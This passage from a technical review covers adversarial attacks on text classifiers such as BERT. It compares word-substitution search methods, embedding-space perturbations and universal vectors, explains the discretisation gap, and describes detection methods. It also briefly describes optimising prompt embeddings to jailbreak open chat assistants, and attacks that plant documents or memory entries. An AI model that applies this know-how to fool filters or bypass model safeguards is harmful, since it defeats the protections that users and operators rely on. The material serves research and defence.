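| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Fake and real news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The fake-news classifier held up best because the attack could easily make real articles look fake, but had much more difficulty making fake articles look real. Older networks did worse than BERT. The accuracy of one, a convolutional network, fell from 89.2% to 0.0% on long film reviews after the attack changed 3.5% of the words.

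### Importance and replaceability

A word can be important and still be a poor target, because none of its synonyms has much effect. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Deleting "great" lowers this by 0.35, and deleting "surprise" lowers it by only 0.10. But replacing "great" with its best synonym lowers the probability by only 0.02, perhaps because the classifier has learned that the synonyms of "great" are also praise, while replacing "surprise" with its best synonym lowers it by 0.45.

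TextFooler would replace "great" first, lowering the probability by 2 percentage points, and then replace "surprise". If the effects add up, the probability ends at 43% and the label changes after two substitutions. Replacing "surprise" alone would have lowered it to 45%, which is enough to change the label.

PWWS, the WordNet attack, avoids this mistake by taking both quantities into account. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, define the saliency Sᵢ of a word as the drop in probability when "unknown" replaces it. They write ΔPᵢ for the drop that its best substitute causes. The attack replaces words in descending order of

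Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ

If the deletion effects are used as saliencies and the text contains only these two words, the softmax gives "great" a weight of 0.562 and "surprise" a weight of 0.438. The scores are 0.562 × 0.02 ≈ 0.011 for "great" and 0.438 × 0.45 ≈ 0.197 for "surprise", so PWWS replaces "surprise" first.

The softmax also makes saliency the weaker of the two factors. The ratio of two words' weights is e raised to the difference between their saliencies, here e^0.25, or 1.28. If both saliencies lie between 0 and 1, this ratio cannot exceed 2.72. The effects of the best substitutes can differ by a factor of 20 or more, as they do here. For "great" to rank first, its best synonym would have to lower the probability by more than 0.35.

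Experiments by Ren and colleagues suggest that replaceability made the difference. They attacked a convolutional network on IMDB, using the same WordNet candidates in three different orders. Replacing words in reading order cut accuracy from 86.6% to 10.0% and changed 15.1% of the words. Ordering by saliency alone was hardly better, cutting accuracy to 9.6% and changing 14.4% of the words. PWWS cut accuracy to 5.5% and changed only 3.8% of the words. On a second network, saliency did slightly worse than reading order.

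The drawback is that PWWS needs more queries. It has to test every candidate for every word before it makes its first change, whereas TextFooler tests candidates only for the words it reaches.

### How much the order matters

To isolate the effect of the search, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, held the candidates and constraints fixed. The table gives their results for a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews, with candidates from HowNet:

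| Search | Success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% |
| Ranked by gradient size | 77.6% | 189 | 5.6% |
| Ranked by deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% |
| Ranked by "unknown" token | 92.3% | 344 | 4.7% |
| PWWS | 95.1% | 1,300 | 3.1% |
| Full greedy search | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.5% |
| Beam search, 8 texts | 95.6% | 19,810 | 2.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.3% | 11,015 | 4.2% |
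| Particle swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 | 6.1% |

Full greedy search tries every candidate for every unchanged word at each step and keeps the best swap, so it needs no ranking. The number of model queries it makes grows with the square of the text's length, while for ranked attacks it grows in proportion to the length. Particle swarm optimisation, the method of Zang and colleagues, develops 60 altered texts in parallel and copies swaps into each from the best texts found so far.

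With HowNet candidates, a good ranking raised the success rate 20 points above that of random order. With WordNet candidates on the same reviews, the gain was between zero and four points. Even then, ranking by the "unknown" score reduced the share of words changed to 9.0%, compared with 11.2% for random order. The similarity limit may explain some of the large gap with HowNet, because every swap uses up part of the permitted change, and an attack that starts with unimportant words may have little left for the important ones.

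Access to gradients helped little with ranking. In 12 of 15 comparisons, deleting words and replacing them with the "unknown" token ranked them at least as well as gradient size did, so a black-box attacker who can see probabilities has almost no disadvantage at this stage beyond needing more queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranked attacks for long texts or when queries are limited, and beam search for texts of a sentence or two.

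In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found that simple nearest-neighbour rules, which choose swaps without querying the victim model, had substantial success under the usual constraints and succeeded almost every time without them. These rules needed about a tenth of the queries, and elaborate optimisation brought no improvement under the constraints. They conclude that the standard tests are too easy and their constraints too strict to show which search is better.

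### When words interact

Any search that evaluates swaps one at a time can miss a more effective combination. Suppose replacing word A lowers the probability by 0.10 and replacing B or C alone lowers it by 0.02, but replacing B and C together lowers it by 0.50. A greedy search limited to two changes replaces A first, then B or C, and lowers the probability by about 0.12 instead of 0.50.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best set of at most m word replacements is NP-hard, even for some classifiers with a simple, convex output function. They showed that a method for solving this problem would also solve subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial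 in the length of the text. This result concerns the worst case, and many actual reviews may be easy.

Greedy search does come with a guarantee if the effects of swaps never reinforce each other. Let f(S) be the highest score for the attacker's chosen label that replacements within a set of words S can produce. The function f is submodular if, for any set X contained in a larger set Y and any word w outside both,

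f(X ∪ {w}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {w}) − f(Y)

In other words, a swap adds less when the attacker has already changed more words. The example above breaks this rule, because replacing C adds 0.02 by itself and 0.48 after B has been replaced. If f is submodular, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase.

Achieving 63% of the largest possible increase does not guarantee a changed label. If the attacker needs to push a score above zero and the best swaps would raise it from −2 to 1, greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least about −0.1, which is not enough. The guarantee also applies only to full greedy search, which compares all remaining words at every step, and not to an attack that ranks the words once and never revises the ranking.

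Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two narrow kinds of network. The first is a convolutional network without a softmax layer, whose windows of words don't overlap and whose final weights are all zero or positive. For this network, the attacker may use only replacements that don't lower any filter's output. The second is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, with a single hidden unit, positive weights and an activation function that rises ever more slowly. BERT meets neither set of conditions. Yoo and colleagues suggest that f may still be roughly submodular for BERT, since greedy search came close to beam search in most of their tests. The largest gap for BERT was about six points, on short film reviews.

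The attack by Lei and colleagues picks the five words with the largest gradients and tries combinations of their replacements, which lets it catch some interactions between words. Against a convolutional network on news articles, it succeeded 45.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% for a greedy search that changed one word at a time, and took about a fifth as long. Lei and colleagues think part of the advantage arose because the victim model had a source of randomness switched on, which hid the effect of small changes.

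### Evolutionary search

A genetic algorithm, which recombines the most promising members of a population of altered texts, can keep a word swap that looks useless by itself until it is combined with another swap that makes it useful. The latest example is GAversary, presented in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026).

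GAversary stores each altered text as a list of positions and replacement words. It builds the first population by making up to five changes to the original. A child then inherits each of its parents' replacements with a probability of one half. The attack never ranks words by importance. For a further change, it picks a word at random, excluding function words, and looks at up to four words on either side. It collects candidates whose counter-fitted vectors fit this context and chooses the one that moves the classifier furthest towards a wrong answer.

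Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE, which takes candidates from a masked language model, and with A2T, which ranks words by gradient. These are the results for BERT:

| Attack | MR accuracy | Words changed | Queries | AG News accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | – | – | 95.1% | – | – |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
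| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

GAversary did the most damage, but used about twice as many queries as BAE and seven to eight times as many as A2T. It also searches a larger space than the other attacks because it sets no limit on sentence similarity and does not check parts of speech. In one review, it replaced "the" with "per". When Yoo and colleagues gave every search the same candidates and constraints, their genetic algorithm beat beam search in only one of 15 comparisons and used more queries in 11. GAversary's lead may therefore come from its looser constraints rather than its genetic algorithm.

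The reported query counts may leave out some runs of the victim model. The paper gives the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another. Even with 20 texts and five changes to each, the first population takes 100 changes, and choosing each replacement requires at least one run of the model. Yet the reported average for a convolutional network on MR was 92 queries.

Evolutionary search can require far more queries. In IMDB tests in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025), particle swarm succeeded on every text but averaged 104,624 queries. PWWS succeeded on 97.4% with 1,439 queries, and TextFooler on 99.0% with 107. TextFooler's original paper reported 1,134 queries, more than ten times as many, so these counts are comparable only within this study. The study's own attack needed 27 queries because it takes its swaps from a list prepared in advance using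 other reviews.

### Groups of words, found from labels alone

All the scores so far require probabilities or access to the model's weights. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) needs only the predicted labels. It changes many words at once and counts how often the label stays the same.

The retention precision p_S of a set of words S is the probability that the label stays the same when S is kept intact and the rest of the text is changed at random. The attack looks for a small set, called a pivot set, whose p_S is above a chosen threshold. Unlike deletion, which tests whether the classifier's label depends on a word, retention precision measures whether a group of words is enough to keep the label the same.

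The attack first replaces random words with "unknown" and skips the text if the label almost never changes. Otherwise, it builds a set of words, one at a time, until keeping them preserves the label often enough to pass a threshold. In the review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" preserved the label more often than keeping any other single word, but the set passed the threshold only after the attack added "character". The attack then replaces the words in the set with near neighbours from the counter-fitted space.

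Estimating p_S for every possible addition would use up the query budget, so Liang and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines with few pulls. Here each candidate set is a machine, and each pull is one query with a fresh random alteration. The algorithm keeps upper and lower bounds on every p_S and uses its next queries on the sets that are hardest to tell apart, so few go to clearly weak candidates.

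With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack changed BERT's label on 47.5% of the short reviews in MR, compared with 41.3% for the best of seven other label-only attacks. On long Yelp reviews it succeeded only 9.7% of the time, the same as the best other attack, but it changed 1.0% of the words rather than 2.1%. On Amazon reviews it came second. Against Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that Liang and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task, it succeeded on 32.1% of MR reviews, two percentage points more than the next-best attack.

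The pivot sets help, but the attack gets most of its success without them. When Liang and colleagues chose the sets at random, success against an older network fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. One reason may be that a group of words can be sufficient for a label without being necessary for it. If a review contains both "great" and "superb", keeping either may preserve the label, so replacing only one may not change it. The search for the set is also greedy, so it can overlook a pair in which neither word stands out alone. Liang and colleagues note that beam search might find better sets but would need more queries.

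### Using the rankings to detect altered texts

A defender can compute importance scores too, and usually has the model's weights. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) uses these scores to detect altered texts. It ranks the words of an incoming text by importance, masks the top 20 one at a time, and measures how far each mask shifts the model's representation of the whole text. The shift is one minus the cosine between the average final-layer vectors before and after masking. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled examples, then classifies the text as adversarial or not from the sequence of importance scores and shifts.

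Altered texts were about twice as sensitive as unaltered ones, with an average shift of 0.028 compared with 0.014 for words chosen by gradient. Randomly chosen words gave almost the same ratio, 1.88 compared with 1.93 for gradient-chosen words. The instability therefore seems to affect the altered text as a whole, not just its important words.

The choice of words still made a large difference to detection. The table shows the reported accuracies, averaged over three datasets and two models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, both successors of BERT. Half the test texts were adversarial, so guessing would score 50%. DeepWordBug, the attack by Gao and colleagues, misspells important words instead of replacing them.

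| Attack to detect | Random words | Attention rollout | Grad-SAM | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 78% | 79% | 85% | 89% |
| BERT-Attack | 71% | 73% | 80% | 83% |
| DeepWordBug | 83% | 85% | 89% | 93% |

Attention was barely better than random selection, and adding gradients to it recovered more than half of the difference. The two rankings differed most on heavily altered texts. On Yelp, with up to six altered words, the 20 words with the largest gradients included over 80% of the altered ones. Beyond six, the share found by attention fell quickly, to below 40% in the most heavily altered texts, while the share found by gradients fell less. Attention came closer to gradients on misspellings, and for one model on AG News it detected them slightly better (90.2% compared with 89.7%).

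Finding the altered words and detecting the attack are related but separate tasks. For BERT-Attack, rankings that put the altered words nearer the top also gave better detection, with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation was 0.52 for TextFooler, and there was none for DeepWordBug. DeepWordBug's misspellings may disturb the representation enough for the detector to detect them whichever words the ranking selects.

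A rival method that measures how sharply the loss rises around a text did better than GPS against BERT-Attack on both IMDB and Yelp, by up to seven points. GPS also depends on being trained on a similar attack. A detector trained on TextFooler examples transferred well to BERT-Attack, with an F1 score of 0.84, while one trained only on misspellings scored 0.94 on misspellings and 0.65 on BERT-Attack.

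## Adversarial changes made directly to embeddings

An attacker who can change embeddings directly does not need a candidate set or a ranking of words, and can follow the gradient to a wrong answer in a few steps.

### The objective

Let X be the embeddings of a text. For 20 tokens in the smaller BERT model, X is a table of 20 rows and 768 columns, or 15,360 numbers. An embedding-space adversary is a table δ of the same shape that the attacker adds to X. The most damaging one solves

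max L(f(X + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the classifier, y the correct label, L the loss and ε the budget. The size ‖δ‖ is usually either the ordinary length (the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries) or the largest single entry, ignoring its sign (the ℓ∞ norm).

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied this objective for images. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) applied it to BERT and similar models. They kept ε small to preserve the meaning and assumed the label should then stay the same. X + δ isn't text, so nobody can check this assumption by reading it.

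They also call their embedding-space adversary "strictly stronger" than one limited to text. This is true if there is no budget, because swapping one token for another also changes the embedding. With a small budget it may be false, because even the nearest word may be too far away. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the ℓ∞ distances between the 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. The median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour was 0.106 and the smallest was 0.030, while the paper's budgets were 0.001 to 0.002. A proof that a model behaves well within such a budget therefore covers no word swaps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe small embedding perturbations as the standard setting for proofs about transformers such as BERT.

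### One step or many

The one-step method uses the same straight-line estimate as the first-order score of a word swap: a perturbation δ raises the loss by roughly g · δ, where g is the gradient. Among all perturbations of length ε, this is largest for the one that points along the gradient:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get g.
2. Set δ = ε g / ‖g‖.
3. Run the model on X + δ.

With a gradient of (0.5, −2) and a budget of 0.1, δ is about (0.024, −0.097), and the estimated rise in the loss is 0.21. If the budget instead limits each entry, the best choice is δ = ε · sign(g), which moves each entry by 0.1. Here that gives (0.1, −0.1) and an estimated rise of 0.25. This version is the fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced for images.

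The estimate is reliable only near the original embeddings. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start with δ at zero or at a small random value.
2. Compute the gradient g at X + δ.
3. Add α g / ‖g‖ to δ, where α is the step size.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are done.

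Despite its name, projected gradient descent moves up the gradient when an attacker uses it, because the aim is to raise the loss. Running K steps takes K forward and backward passes, and the method may stop at a local maximum instead of the worst point overall. Mądry and colleagues tested this on five images by starting from 100,000 random points around each, and the final losses for any one image were very similar. Their evidence is for image classifiers, and it doesn't rule out a rare, much worse perturbation.

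Random perturbations of the same size are far weaker. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, explain that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. In d dimensions, the cosine between the two is typically around 1/√d, which is 0.036 for one BERT embedding and 0.008 for a text of 20 tokens. By the straight-line estimate, a random change to the whole text therefore has less than a hundredth of the effect of the one-step method, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

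### Perturbations as a training tool

Miyato and colleagues used embedding perturbations to train a recurrent network, not to produce misleading texts. At each training step they computed a one-step perturbation and trained the network to give the correct label both with and without it. This is a form of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. They also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because otherwise the network could have made a fixed-length perturbation harmless by learning very long embeddings.

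Training with adversarial changes to the embeddings lowered the error rate on IMDB film reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%, while training with random noise gave 7.20%. The adversarial training also improved the embeddings, moving "bad" from the third-nearest neighbour of "good" to the nineteenth.

Miyato and colleagues wrote that they did not intend their method as a defence, because the perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Later researchers tested whether it protects against word swaps anyway. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) adapted the method by building each perturbation from directions towards other words in the vocabulary. People can then read the perturbation as a suggested substitution, although a mixture of several directions still generally ends at a point between words.

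### One vector for every token

All the perturbations so far are specific to one text. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, looked for a single vector of 768 numbers that misleads BERT when added to every token of every text. They maximised the average loss over N training texts:

max (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(Xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here "Xᵢ + δ" means adding the same δ to each row of Xᵢ. The algorithm is PGD run over many texts. For each batch of 32, it computes the gradient with respect to the shared vector, takes a step, and shrinks the vector to length ε if it is longer than that. The gradient for the shared vector is the sum of the gradients at all the tokens, so directions that help at one token and hurt at another cancel out.

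The vectors were trained on SST-2 and three other tasks, and tested on separate data. The other tasks are to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA). The CoLA score is a correlation, where 0 is no better than chance.

| Task | Measure | No change | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 | Random vector, ε = 0.2 |
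|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.2% | 82.3% | 70.4% | 58.5% | 93.1% |
| QNLI | Accuracy | 91.8% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 84.4% | 49.9% | 91.5% |
| MRPC | Accuracy or F1 | 88.2% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 88.4% |
| CoLA | Correlation | 0.585 | 0.580 | 0.566 | 0.278 | 0.168 | 0.578 |

On SST-2, the trained vector turned at least 37% of the correct answers into wrong ones, while a random vector of the same length had no measurable effect. The resulting accuracy of 58.5% may understate the trained vector's effect, because a vector that pushed every sentence towards the same label would still leave about half the answers right. Gao and Oates do not break down the results by label.

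The budget is also less strict than it looks because it limits the change to each token, not to the whole text. With 20 tokens and ε = 0.2, the total perturbation can reach a length of about 0.89.

Gao and Oates also trained a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary. This attack was weaker than using one shared vector, leaving accuracy at 60.8% on SST-2 and 90.8% on QNLI for ε = 0.2, even though making all the vectors identical would reproduce the shared-vector attack. This is probably because most tokens are rare, so their vectors get little training, while every token in every text helps to train a shared vector.

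Gao and Oates needed only a tenth of the SST-2 training data to find a damaging vector. With ε = 0.15 and a different optimiser, accuracy was 66.3% with 10% of the data, 59.2% with 20% and 66.2% with 90%, with no trend in between. All of these are below the 70.4% in the table for the same ε, so the vector from the main experiment was apparently not the worst possible.

### Neighbourhood overlap

For images, "imperceptible" means that a person can't see the change. Gao and Oates accept that this makes no sense for embeddings, which people can't read, and propose another measure. For each token t, they find its five nearest neighbours in the vocabulary by cosine similarity, before and after the perturbation, and compute

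NI(t) = |N_before(t) ∩ N_after(t)| / min(|N_before(t)|, |N_after(t)|)

If four of the five neighbours are the same, the score is 0.8. The score for a perturbation is the average over all tokens in the vocabulary. These are the scores for SST-2 at ε = 0.2:

| Perturbation | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| One vector for all tokens | 0.835 | 0.888 |
| A separate vector for each token | 0.654 | 0.719 |

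The shared vectors score well, but mostly for a reason unrelated to being hard to notice. The two random perturbations differ by 0.17, which implies that Gao and Oates shifted the whole vocabulary and then looked for neighbours within it. If they had compared each shifted token with the original vocabulary, the two should have scored about the same, since each moves every token by the same distance in a random direction. Adding the same vector to every token leaves the straight-line distances between tokens unchanged, so a shared vector would score a perfect 1 on those distances, whatever its length. The scores are lower only because cosine similarity also depends on where the vectors lie relative to zero.

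The measure also does not capture whether any word lies at the perturbed position or whether neighbouring words mean the same thing. Miyato and colleagues found that "bad" can be a close neighbour of "good".

### From the vector back to text

The simplest way to turn a perturbed embedding back into text is to take the nearest token. When the perturbation is small, this tends to return the original token. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, tried this on the language model Llama 3.2 3B. They used one-step perturbations with a total budget of 0.1 on six tasks, from detecting anger in tweets to summarising news, and every perturbed embedding was still closest to its original token. Yet a PGD attack on the embeddings, which may have used more steps, reduced the model's average score on the six tasks from 53.2 to 32.3.

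Gao and Oates used a procedure that forces a change:

1. For every token in the vocabulary, find the closest neighbour after the perturbation.
2. In each text, replace one token with its neighbour. Choose the token whose neighbour is furthest away by cosine distance.

The first step produces a fixed dictionary with one replacement per token. The second step picks the position where the swap changes the embedding most, which may not be where it affects the classifier most. Neither step checks the loss, the label or the meaning.

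It is also unclear how much the trained vector contributes. On CoLA, the overlap score at ε = 0.2 was 0.863, so most of a token's close neighbours were already close before the perturbation. Many of the same swaps might therefore occur with a random vector, or with no vector at all. Gao and Oates report no comparison with a random vector, which would have tested this.

They print five examples, all from CoLA:

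| Original | Changed | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| the bears sniffed | a bears sniffed | Acceptable → unacceptable |
| i walk and dana runs. | i walk, dana runs. | Acceptable → unacceptable |
| sue gave to bill a book. | sue gave to bill the book. | Acceptable → unacceptable |
| terry delighted. | terry delighted; | Unacceptable → acceptable |
| dana walking and leslie running. | dana walking, leslie running. | Unacceptable → acceptable |

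The first is not an adversarial example, because "A bears sniffed" is ungrammatical and the classifier was right to change its answer. The second is debatable, because many style guides reject a comma between two full sentences. The other three look like classifier mistakes. For instance, a semicolon does not repair "terry delighted", which lacks an object.

All five swaps involve articles, "and" or punctuation. Attacks such as TextFooler leave function words alone, and in a test of grammar, swapping these words is most likely to change the correct label. Gao and Oates concede that their altered sentences are unlikely to be acceptable English, but argue that the classifier is still easy to confuse. A later survey, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), reprints the second example and says the method preserves meaning, but even that would not establish that a sentence is grammatical.

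The paper reports no success rate for the altered texts on CoLA or any other task. The fall from 92.9% to 58.5% on SST-2 applies only to the vectors.

### Who could carry out such an attack

An attacker can use an embedding-space adversary only if they can write numbers into the model's input layer. Someone who can only submit text cannot do this, even with a copy of the weights, because the deployed classifier looks up its own embeddings for the text it receives. For example, a person who downloads one of the filters released by Minko and colleagues can fool that copy with perturbed embeddings, but needs actual words to fool the same filter on someone else's server.

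Embedding attacks are a more direct threat when the attacker wants to use the model itself. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes these attacks on openly released chat assistants. The attacker runs the model and optimises some of the prompt's embeddings until an affirmative answer to a request becomes likely. The changes don't need a size limit, since nobody has to read the altered prompt.

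An attacker without access to the victim model can still search among the vectors of a different model. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists one such attack. It perturbs the internal vectors of the attacker's own text generator, which then writes a paraphrase of the original text for the victim to classify.

Defenders control the input layer, so they can use a universal vector to detect altered texts. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, computed one for a BERT classifier, starting from unrelated sentences instead of its training data. Their detector classifies each incoming text with and without the vector, at half strength, and flags the text if the two labels differ. This works because altered texts tend to lie close to the point where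 the label changes, so a small shift is enough to change it. On altered texts from successful TextFooler attacks, the detector was right 83.7% of the time on SST-2 and 95.8% on AG News. When failed attacks were included, accuracy dropped to 80.7% and 88.6%.

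## Why the effect shrinks when embeddings are turned back into words

The discretisation gap measures how much of an attack's effect disappears when the attacker exchanges the perturbed embeddings for those of real words. Let s be the classifier's score for the correct label, X + δ the perturbed embeddings and X′ the embeddings of the words that the attacker obtains from them. The perturbation lowers the score by s(X) − s(X + δ), and the words lower it by s(X) − s(X′). The difference between the two is

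gap = s(X′) − s(X + δ)

If the gap is zero, the words do as much damage as the perturbation.

### An example with four words

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and that a positive review contained the word "great". The classifier's score is the first coordinate of that word's embedding, and the label changes to negative when the score falls below 0.6. The vocabulary has four words:

| Word | Embedding | Score | Distance from "great" |
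|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| superb | (1.2, 0.3) | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| fine | (0.8, 0.9) | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| awful | (−1, 0.2) | −1.0 | 2.01 |

The score falls fastest if the first coordinate decreases and the second stays the same. A shift of −0.5 leads to the point (0.5, 0), where the score is 0.5 and the label is negative. But the nearest word to this point is still "great", at a distance of 0.5, followed by "superb" at 0.76. Rounding to the nearest word restores the original review, so the gap is 0.5, the whole effect of the shift. If the attacker rules out "great" and takes the next nearest word, "superb", the score rises to 1.2.

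A shift of −1.2 leads to (−0.2, 0), where the nearest word is "awful". The label changes, but the review is now negative, so this is not an adversarial example.

"Fine" is the only word in this vocabulary that lowers the score and keeps the review positive. Rounding never produces it, because the nearest word is "great" up to a shift of −1.01 and "awful" beyond that. Even choosing "fine" directly lowers the score by only 0.2, to 0.8, so a single swap can reduce the gap only from 0.5 to 0.3 without changing the meaning. The attacker can still lower the score further by swapping another word in the text. If a second swap lowers it by another 0.25 and the effects add up, the score ends at 0.55 and the label changes.

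### How the effect gets lost

Small perturbations round back to the original word. This is certain if a token moves by less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, because the original is still the closest token. The nearest neighbour of "great" is "superb", 0.36 away, so any shift shorter than 0.18 rounds back to "great". In BERT-tiny, the median ℓ∞ distance to the nearest token is 0.106, so a perturbation of a typical token has to change at least one entry of its embedding by at least 0.053 before rounding can give a different token. That is more than 25 times the largest perturbation allowed in the proofs about that model.

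In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.2 3B, every perturbed embedding rounded back to its original token. The average shift per token was 0.0075 for short tweets and 0.0013 for news articles. At every position, the perturbed embedding's cosine similarity to the original token exceeded its similarity to any other token by at least 0.07. The problem is worse for longer texts, because a limit on the whole text's perturbation leaves less for each token. If a perturbation of total length ε is spread equally over n tokens, each moves by ε/√n.

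Large perturbations can reach other words, but they leave the region where the gradient is accurate. Even if the attacker recomputes the gradient along the way, rounding to a real word adds a final, often long step that the gradient doesn't guide. In the example, the shift of −1.2 ends 0.82 away from "awful", and a real network's output can change a lot over that distance.

The nearest word may also lie in the wrong direction. Words are arranged in the embedding space mainly by how people use them, and the direction that misleads a classifier need not point towards any word. In their survey of how text models handle unfamiliar data, Li and colleagues warn that the nearest token to a perturbed embedding will probably differ in meaning from the original, because even the closest usable token can be far away. The nearest token may even mean the opposite, so Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021),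 in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, filter antonyms out of their attack's results.

Finally, rounding treats each position separately, although the attacker optimised all of them together. If two changes have a large effect only in combination and one of them rounds back to the original word, most of the effect is lost. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025), which describes an attack on search systems, similarly argues that when tokens are swapped one at a time, following the gradient of a single token is not consistent with optimising the whole document.

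Few permitted combinations of words mislead the model, so an attacker is unlikely to find one by luck. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) sampled permitted versions of a text at random to estimate the share that are harmless. About 740 samples are enough to estimate this share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. On IMDB, a deliberate search misled BERT on more than 89% of reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for over 90% of reviews, a random permitted version had more than a 90% chance of leaving the answer correct.

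There is also no fast general method for finding the best words. *MEMSAD* (2026) presents a detector for planted entries in the memory of AI agents and examines how hard it is for an attacker to find inputs that evade it. The attacker can find the best embedding in polynomial time as long as the same units of the network stay active, but the problem becomes hard when every vector has to be the embedding of an actual token.

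### HotFlip and the first-order score

Instead of finding a good vector and looking for a word near it, an attacker can estimate the effect of every real word directly. The estimate comes from the Taylor expansion of the loss L around the current embedding e:

L(e′) = L(e) + g · (e′ − e) + ½ (e′ − e)ᵀ H (e′ − e) + …

Here e′ is the embedding of the new word, g is the gradient at e, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Dropping everything after the gradient term gives the first-order score, g · (e′ − e).

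The same calculation works for the score in the four-word example, except that the attacker wants a negative number. The gradient is (1, 0), so the first-order scores are 0.2 for "superb", −0.2 for "fine" and −2 for "awful". These scores are exact because the classifier's score is linear. An attacker who excludes "awful" with a synonym list will choose "fine", which could not be found by rounding.

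Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced this method for attacks on text. They wrote it in terms of one-hot vectors, which have one entry for each item in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current item and 0 everywhere else. A network turns such a vector into an embedding by multiplying it by the embedding table, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for word b is g · e_b. Replacing a with b lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is

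∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a = g · e_b − g · e_a = g · (e_b − e_a)

which is the first-order score again.

HotFlip is fast because one forward and one backward pass give a score for every possible single swap, about 600,000 of them for a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000. To change several tokens, it uses beam search and computes a new gradient after each change, so each estimate is based on the current text. With a beam of 10 and three changes, this takes about 30 forward and 30 backward passes, while testing every swap at every stage would take about 18 million forward passes.

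Some later versions leave out g · e_a. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack that plants documents for a language model to retrieve, ranks candidates by g · e_b alone. This doesn't change the order at a single position, because g · e_a is the same for every candidate there. But it can give the wrong order when the attacker compares positions. Suppose g · e_a is 5 at one position and the best candidate's g · e_b is 5.5, while at another position the values are 1 and 2. The second swap has the larger estimated effect, 1 compared with 0.5, but the shortened formula ranks the first swap higher.

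Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly to change single characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto moved a classifier from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. By changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack misled the classifier on more than 90% of news items, even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong label.

The attack did much worse at the level of words. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional network trained on film reviews and required each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word and to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. They also excluded stop words and other forms of the same word. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews the network had classified correctly. In one of them, "good" became "terrific" in an otherwise very negative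 review.

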